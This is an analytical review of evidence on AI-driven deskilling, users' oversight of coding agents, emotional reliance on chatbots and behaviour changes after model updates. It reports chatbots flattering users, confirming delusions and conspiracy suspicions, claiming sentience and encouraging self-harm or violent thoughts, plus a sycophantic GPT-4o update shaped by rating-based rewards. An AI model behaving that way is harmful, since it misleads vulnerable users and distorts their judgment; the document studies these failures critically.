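In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors at four centres in Poland lost skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the system was on only on randomly chosen days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

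The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

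The trial randomised the days on which doctors used AI, but it couldn't randomise the periods before and after the system arrived, and other things changed between those periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

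When the doctors used AI after its introduction, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. This is further reason for doubt, because a loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain a lower rate with AI, whereas a change in the patients or the workload would lower detection both with and without it. The difference may be due to chance, however. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same numbers that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill had already declined.

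The study also does not show that patients were harmed. Detecting adenomas is a proxy for preventing cancer, and the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a similar system. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment, neither group's detection rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

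This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. They also gained nothing from the system while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and never depended on it much. Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were switching between assisted and unassisted work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, so the effect may be real but temporary. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points to another reassuring sign in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline. But doctors can improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss.

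In a reply to their critics, three of the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. One of the critical letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), argues that some loss of skill may be acceptable. If a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may turn their attention to something more useful. The loss becomes dangerous when the tool is unavailable or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to schedule regular practice without AI and to record performance with and without it separately, which would give them the data to detect a decline.

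### Learning with the machine

A related problem is that beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The participants were mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python for at least a year but had never used Trio. Half of them completed two coding tasks with an AI assistant, and the other half did the same tasks without one. They all then took a quiz, which had 14 questions according to the developer news site DevClass (2026).

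Anthropic, which supported the research, reported that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such trials. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to notice when an assistant's code is wrong. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

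Because the trial assigned people at random, it is stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but it measured something other than the loss of a skill. A quiz at the end of a single session also can't show whether the gap would last, and with 52 people, the size of the effect is uncertain.

How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. Participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). But the researchers didn't assign these habits, so the people who asked questions may have been keener to learn already, and might have scored well in either group. It may still be good advice for beginners to ask questions and write the code themselves.

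The same difficulty arises with more advanced programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studied the practice records of competitive programmers for signs of AI help, such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer rapid retries. Among recent entrants who reached a major contest that prohibits AI, those whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern tended to perform better without AI. Yao's explanation is that people who had let AI replace their practice failed to qualify, so they are missing from the comparison. The signs are also ambiguous, because a programmer who is improving without AI will also get more solutions right at the first attempt.

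### Checking and approval in live use

Companies can directly observe some of the checking that users do. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a piece of code. Users in those conversations gave fuller instructions, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning than users in the other conversations.

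Users may have trusted the work because it looked finished, or they may have checked it in ways the conversation doesn't record, such as running a program or showing a draft to a colleague. The sample also excluded conversations with only one exchange, so it would have missed people who took the first answer and left. Anthropic couldn't calculate an overreliance rate from this data because it didn't know which of Claude's replies were wrong.

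Records from Claude Code are more detailed, since Anthropic can follow a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it.

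In Anthropic's interpretation, people learn to let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked (32% of cases), so at least some were following the work closely. Anthropic's own staff also seem to have gained from giving the agent more freedom. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

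The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, but someone using automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions can increase even if people pay no more attention than before. The rate also depends on the length of a turn. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per action than a beginner makes. The agent also probably worked well for people who reach 750 sessions, since others will have given up.

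Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some things carefully, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it contains an error.

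The experiment with planted commands supports Anthropic's suspicion much better than the 97% does, because the right response was known. If people who review every command miss most of the dangerous ones, those who switch to automatic approval lose little protection. The growth of automatic approval is then poor evidence of growing overreliance, since much of the overreliance was there already, and it isn't good evidence of justified trust either. To tell the two apart, Anthropic would need to compare how often serious errors get past new and experienced users doing similar work.

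The closest evidence it has published is a comparison of sessions from May and June 2026 flagged by its safety systems. A model judged 6.3% of the manually approved sessions to contain a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their mode, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. The comparison is also between approval by people and approval by a classifier, so it can't show whether people who approve everything without a classifier have good reason to.

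On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Automatic approval on those plans will now increase because people leave the setting alone, so it has become a worse measure of trust.

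## Emotional dependence and surrendered judgment

Many people ask chatbots for comfort or for advice about their lives. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, advice on coping or other help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, reports that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, according to an internal document that an OpenAI employee gave the New York Times. Nearly half of those conversations were about relationships and other problems between people.

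Much of the emotional support and personal advice that people get from AI systems is probably ordinary support that leaves their relationships and judgment intact. Emotional reliance is attachment to an AI system at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Users delegate their judgment when they let the system decide what is true, what is right or what to do in matters that depend on their own values. Researchers can't score a decision such as whether to leave a partner against correct answers, as they can with a programming quiz.

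The boundary between ordinary support and emotional reliance is hard to draw in practice. A widower might talk to a chatbot for an hour every evening. If he sleeps better and still visits his daughter on Sundays, the chatbot is giving him ordinary support, but if he starts cancelling the visits to keep talking, he has become emotionally reliant on it. Bereaved people often withdraw anyway, so even someone who knew about the cancellations couldn't be sure of the reason, and they might not appear in the conversation log.

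A woman who asks a chatbot to write a message ending her relationship may have already decided to leave and need help only with the wording, perhaps because she is writing in a second language. Another woman may send the same request because the chatbot told her to leave. The request alone doesn't show which woman has delegated the decision to the chatbot.

Emotional reliance and delegated judgment can also occur separately. A person may ask a chatbot whether to shower or eat first without feeling any affection for it, and someone who calls a chatbot her husband may ignore its advice about money. A person who quits a job because a chatbot "partner" disapproves of it shows both, and a company that measures the two separately will count that person in both.

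### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use and wellbeing. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. The joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, describes this as an analysis of nearly 40 million "interactions", which readers could easily mistake for the number of conversations.

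The researchers compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 on at least one day of the study, with a random sample of its users. Most conversations contained no emotional cues. Even among the heaviest users, only a small group often had emotional conversations, and its members were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

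Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 replies to a survey. Heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to see ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who never used the site. The researchers checked the classifiers on only a small internal set of examples. Neither the survey nor the logs can show whether heavy use led to emotional attachment or whether people prone to attachment chose to use ChatGPT heavily.

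The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot (text, neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and a conversation topic (a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything the participant liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use. Only the findings about the effects of chatbot type and topic show cause, because only those two factors were randomly assigned.

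| Finding | Does it show cause? |
|---|---|
| People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.35 | Yes, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random |
| At equal usage, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text | Only partly, because the comparison adjusts for usage, which the type of chatbot had changed |
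| Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks | No, because every participant used a chatbot |
| People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable | No, because participants chose how long to use it |

Adjusting for usage can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. Suppose someone who would talk to a text chatbot for four minutes would talk to a voice chatbot for six. Among people who talk to their chatbot for five minutes, the text users are then keener than average for their group, and the voice users are less keen than average for theirs. If keener people are also lonelier, the voice chatbot will look better than it is. The estimated differences were also small, between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales that run up to four or five.

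The link between heavy use and worse outcomes has received much attention, but OpenAI and MIT Media Lab say they could not establish causation for it in the trial. Fang and colleagues also note that the changes over time could be due to holidays or the season, since they had no group without a chatbot. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any that developed in the first few days. The average participant used the chatbot for only 5.32 minutes a day, far less than the people clinicians worry about.

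At equal usage, people assigned to discuss personal topics with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on it. Among heavy users, dependence was higher in those with impersonal topics. These comparisons have the same weakness as those between voice and text, but they suggest that a company could accurately count emotional language in its logs and still misjudge who is becoming dependent, since people may also come to need a chatbot through everyday questions about history or work.

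### OpenAI's figures and its three measures of improvement

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that this is about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. Outsiders can't correct this number for false alarms without the classifiers' error rates. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so the percentages can't be added together.

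By then, OpenAI had retrained GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, to encourage users to spend time with other people and to avoid confirming delusions. The table shows how far failures fell on each of the three measures OpenAI reported.

| Measure | New model compared with | Material | Emotional reliance | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 | Recent real conversations | about 80% | 65% | 65% |
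| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o, an older model | 507 to 677 responses per subject | 42% | 39% | 52% |
| Automated tests | The previous GPT-5 | Over 1,000 hard conversations per subject | 94% | 89% | 61% |

In OpenAI's automated tests, compliance with its guidelines on emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%, so failures fell by 94%, from 50% to 3%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to handle them badly, so neither compliance rate describes ordinary use. If it chose them partly because the old model had failed on them, some of the gain would have appeared without any improvement in the model, because replies vary and even the old model would do better on a second attempt.

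The 80% figure for live traffic is closest to what users experience, but OpenAI didn't say how often the old model failed. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to 10, or from 5 to 1.

The clinicians compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, whereas the 65% reduction is relative to the August version. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had already reported that the August version gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October version then removed 65% of the remaining failures, it should have had at least 74% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found 39% fewer. Both results can be true because the clinicians judged difficult conversations, and a model can improve more on easy ones. The percentages for live traffic therefore can't be taken as the improvement clinicians would see in hard cases.

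Two clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Chance could account for much of this agreement, since two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time if each called half the responses desirable, and 68% of the time if each called 80% desirable. Labelling errors can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of responses at random, so that two of them agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, the measured share would fall from 43% to 22%, a 49% reduction.

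The 42% reduction may therefore be too low. But some clinicians may disagree with each other because they have different ideas of how a chatbot should treat a lonely person, in which case there is no single true rate to estimate. One of OpenAI's examples shows how this can happen. When a user says they prefer talking to AI, the new model praises human company and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer's columnist objected that this invites the user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot.

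OpenAI also uses the same written guidelines to teach the model and to score it, so a better score shows only that the model follows OpenAI's idea of a good reply more closely. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence than the automated ones about whether that idea is right for the user.

Later safeguards address dangers that build up over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so an increase of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries don't cover emotional reliance, and OpenAI didn't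 report whether they affected users' lives.

### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

Anthropic has studied delegated judgment more closely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could mislead her about whether the land is forest, press her to put jobs above wildlife against her own values, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

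A conversation seldom reveals a user's real values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They rated the risk to each as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risk to beliefs is severe when Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information, and the risk to actions is severe when the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers also rated vulnerability, attachment, dependency and the tendency to treat Claude as an authority, which they regard as conditions that may make distortion more likely, not as disempowerment in themselves.

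The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 and removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred.
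3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what the user and Claude had done.
4. The researchers clustered and summarised the descriptions as in Clio.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total.

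Claude seldom invented false information. More often it agreed with what the user already believed, or claimed to know something it couldn't, such as what another person was thinking. In one cluster it confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others it told users that their partners were narcissists, or wrote romantic messages for them to send word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying.

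Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. In the first group, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In the second, users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these rates a likely lower bound because many people never return to a conversation to report a regret. That is plausible, but the classifier also had to judge which beliefs were false from the user's account alone. A user who says her partner is abusive may be right, and the classifier had no way to check.

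### Why agreement within one level is weak evidence

All these rates depend on how well Claude Opus 4.5 can tell the severity levels apart. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with those of one human reviewer for 50 conversations, with seven ratings per conversation. The model and the reviewer chose the same level in 74% of the 350 pairs and were within one level in 96%. The paper's main text gives only the figure for agreement within one level.

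That standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale. If the reviewer's ratings were spread evenly over the levels, somebody who picked levels at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time. Somebody who rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones. In a sample where 4% of conversations were severe, they would score 96% without finding any severe cases. The researchers made their test harder by adding conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, but 50 conversations are still very few for measuring errors on rare cases.

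Estimates of severe cases depend mostly on how accurately the model separates moderate from severe conversations, but a score for agreement within one level ignores every error between the two. The rate of 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations. The clusters on distorted beliefs contained 7,200 moderate and severe conversations, so the model must have rated roughly 6,060 as moderate. If the model caught every severe case but also rated a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, about 670 of the 1,140 would be mistakes and the true rate would be 0.03%. If it instead made no such mistakes but rated half of the truly severe conversations as moderate, the true rate would be 0.15%. In both examples, all of these ratings would be within one level of the correct one.

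The screening stage adds a smaller error. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model removed about 12% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. To check the severe rate properly, reviewers would need to read a few hundred conversations rated severe and a larger number rated moderate. They could use conversations that users have submitted as feedback, as Sharma and colleagues did for their validation.

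### The rise over time and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers used the same classifiers throughout, so a change in measurement can't explain the rise. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

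Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase was spread over several months, and a new model would be more likely to cause a sudden jump. The people giving ratings may also have changed. As Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will submit complaints about them, so personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause, and the data aren't sufficient to do so.

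Users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Ratings were also above average where users had come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This is what one would expect if people can't see that a belief is false but can see that a message they sent has upset someone. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

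To see whether training could make the problem worse, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is used in training chatbots to predict how good people will find a reply. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices were about as likely to encourage disempowerment as replies picked at random, so it neither favoured such replies, as users appear to, nor penalised them.

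Platformer describes a Stanford study that comes closer to showing the effect on people. More than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers had altered to be less agreeable. People who received flattering replies felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also rated the replies more highly and trusted the chatbot more.

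### Evidence from people who were harmed

Rates from millions of conversations show little about how a serious case develops. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to themselves or their families. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories. It agreed moderately with the researchers on a sample of 560 messages (kappa = 0.57), though the researchers agreed with one another only slightly better.

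Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed to be sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

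These people were not a random sample. Many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but chatbots may flatter people who come to no harm almost as often. The logs do show that chatbots have encouraged dangerous thoughts in real conversations, and reporters had independently confirmed some of the events.

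Outsiders find it hard to study how chatbots affect mental health. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames companies' secrecy for much of what remains unknown, and adds that it is difficult to show how distress leads people to chatbots. *DelusionEval (2026)* argues that developers should test models on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which general collections of chat logs don't cover.

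Lawsuits could produce more evidence, but so far they consist mainly of allegations. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI over claims that included dependency, delusions and suicide, according to Moore and colleagues. In an earlier case, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and weakened its protections to keep users engaged. OpenAI has expressed sympathy and is contesting the case. It said in its August 2025 statement that holding people's attention was not its goal.

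In the same statement, OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that classifiers had let through some harmful content because they underestimated its severity. These admissions are more credible than the allegations because OpenAI had access to the evidence and no reason to exaggerate the fault. In October it reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

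In October 2026, the non-profit Common Sense Media independently tested ChatGPT for Teens, which is supposed to alert parents when a child is in danger. Using more than a dozen accounts, it found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. OpenAI replied that parents' and children's accounts can take hours to link, and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. If so, OpenAI's explanation can't account for all the failures, but the test used too few accounts to estimate how often real families are affected.

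### From better responses to safer users

Concluding from OpenAI's figures that users are safer requires assuming that OpenAI finds the conversations that matter, that the new replies are better for the people who receive them, that those people act on the replies, and that doing so leaves them better off.

OpenAI can measure replies only in the conversations its classifiers find. Suppose ChatGPT used to give 2,000 harmful replies a day, and the classifiers found the more obvious half. If harmful replies fell by 80% in that half and stayed the same in the other, the total would fall by only 40%, to 1,200. Subtle cases may well improve less than obvious ones, because OpenAI can't train its model on examples it hasn't noticed.

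The claim that replies have improved has the best support, because the three measures use different conversations and judges and all show improvement. But the improvement may not extend to delegated judgment. According to Faisal, the leaked OpenAI document also included a warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour. The team had found that, when giving relationship advice, ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions, analyse a situation before it knew enough and give definite answers to questions such as "Will he love me again?" OpenAI told the New York Times that it was working with mental health experts to develop a test of such advice.

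A good reply also has to change what the user does. Sharma and colleagues found a cluster of conversations in which people in acute suicidal crises refused, sometimes angrily, to contact a helpline or anyone else and kept talking only to Claude. A reviewer could rate all of Claude's suggestions as correct even though nobody followed them. OpenAI has published one figure on behaviour. In nearly half of teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. But many conversations end within any given five minutes, so the figure means little without a comparison group that saw no reminder.

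Even people who follow a chatbot's advice may not benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use. Neither found a clear long-term improvement in wellbeing, although participants in one readily took the chatbot's personal advice. Moore and colleagues, however, cite a trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. None of these trials tested the change that OpenAI made in October 2025. Some users whom ChatGPT steers towards human company may also switch to a companion app that doesn't.

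In 2025, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new prevalence figures within a year to show whether the changes had made the problems less common. The May 2026 announcement contained none. The October 2026 report on teenagers gave figures for time spent on ChatGPT, which averaged under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% of teenagers using it for more than three hours without a break. Long sessions may be a warning sign, but a measure of them would miss a widower who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening, even if he had stopped visiting his daughter.

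OpenAI could test this directly by giving a new model to a random group of consenting users some months before everyone else, then asking both groups about loneliness, contact with other people and dependence. Fang and colleagues have already measured all three by questionnaire in nearly 1,000 people. Emotional reliance is rare, so OpenAI would need a much larger trial or participants already at risk. A trial of at-risk people could still show whether the new replies had helped them.

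## Unexpected behaviour after a model update

Companies revise the models behind their chatbots several times a year, and a revision can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. People in the field often call such behaviour "emergent", but they use the word in three senses, and monitoring works much better for some than for others.

"Emergent" can describe an ability that appears as models become larger or more capable, as it does in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Monitoring is a poor way to discover these abilities, because a model might be able to do something dangerous for months before any user asks it to. Evaluators can test for such abilities before release.

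Emergent behaviour can also mean a habit that a model acquires in training without anyone intending it. Monitoring can detect such a habit if it is common enough and somebody thinks to count it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. Its use rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

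The habit came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, its score for nerdiness favoured answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied this score only when the Nerdy setting was on, but the habit spread to answers without it. The company retired the setting in March 2026. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

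Finally, behaviour can emerge from interaction with users or other systems. A chatbot may encourage a delusion over several hundred messages even if each reply is defensible, and agents may react to one another in ways that tests of a single agent don't reveal. Monitoring is most valuable for this kind of behaviour because it may not exist until people use the system, but the company has to examine whole conversations to detect it.

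### Telling the causes apart

A change in behaviour may also have nothing to do with the model. A fault in the software that runs the model can make its answers worse, or the rate of a behaviour can rise because different people have started using the model. To narrow down the cause, a company can run a fixed set of short prompts both on a clean test system and through the live service.

| Cause | Fixed prompts, clean test system | Fixed prompts, live service | New conversations |
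|---|---|---|---|
| Habit learned in training | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Software fault | Same | Changed | Changed |
| New users or new uses | Same | Same | Changed |
| Interaction over long conversations | Same | Same | Changed |

The company has to run each prompt many times, because answers vary and some faults appear only some of the time. New users and long interactions produce the same pattern in this table. To tell these two causes apart, the company could follow users who joined at the same time, or check whether the behaviour becomes more common as conversations get longer.

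### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its updates with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

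For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years.

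OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks. It ran safety evaluations and "offline" evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people who had the old one.

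The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some staff who tested it thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch the update. The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* relays the newspaper's finding that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled it after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

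The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon posted alarming replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several, including one in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

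The detection lag was therefore about three days if the problem began with this update, but it may have begun earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. If earlier versions of GPT-4o already encouraged such beliefs, returning to one of them removed only what the update had added.

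The Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These cases aren't confined to the few days in April, so they can't be used to measure how much harm the update did.

### Why the checks missed it

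None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but its release process did not include either.

The A/B test failed because OpenAI had used ratings both to train the model and to help judge it, which is an example of the problem described by Goodhart's law.

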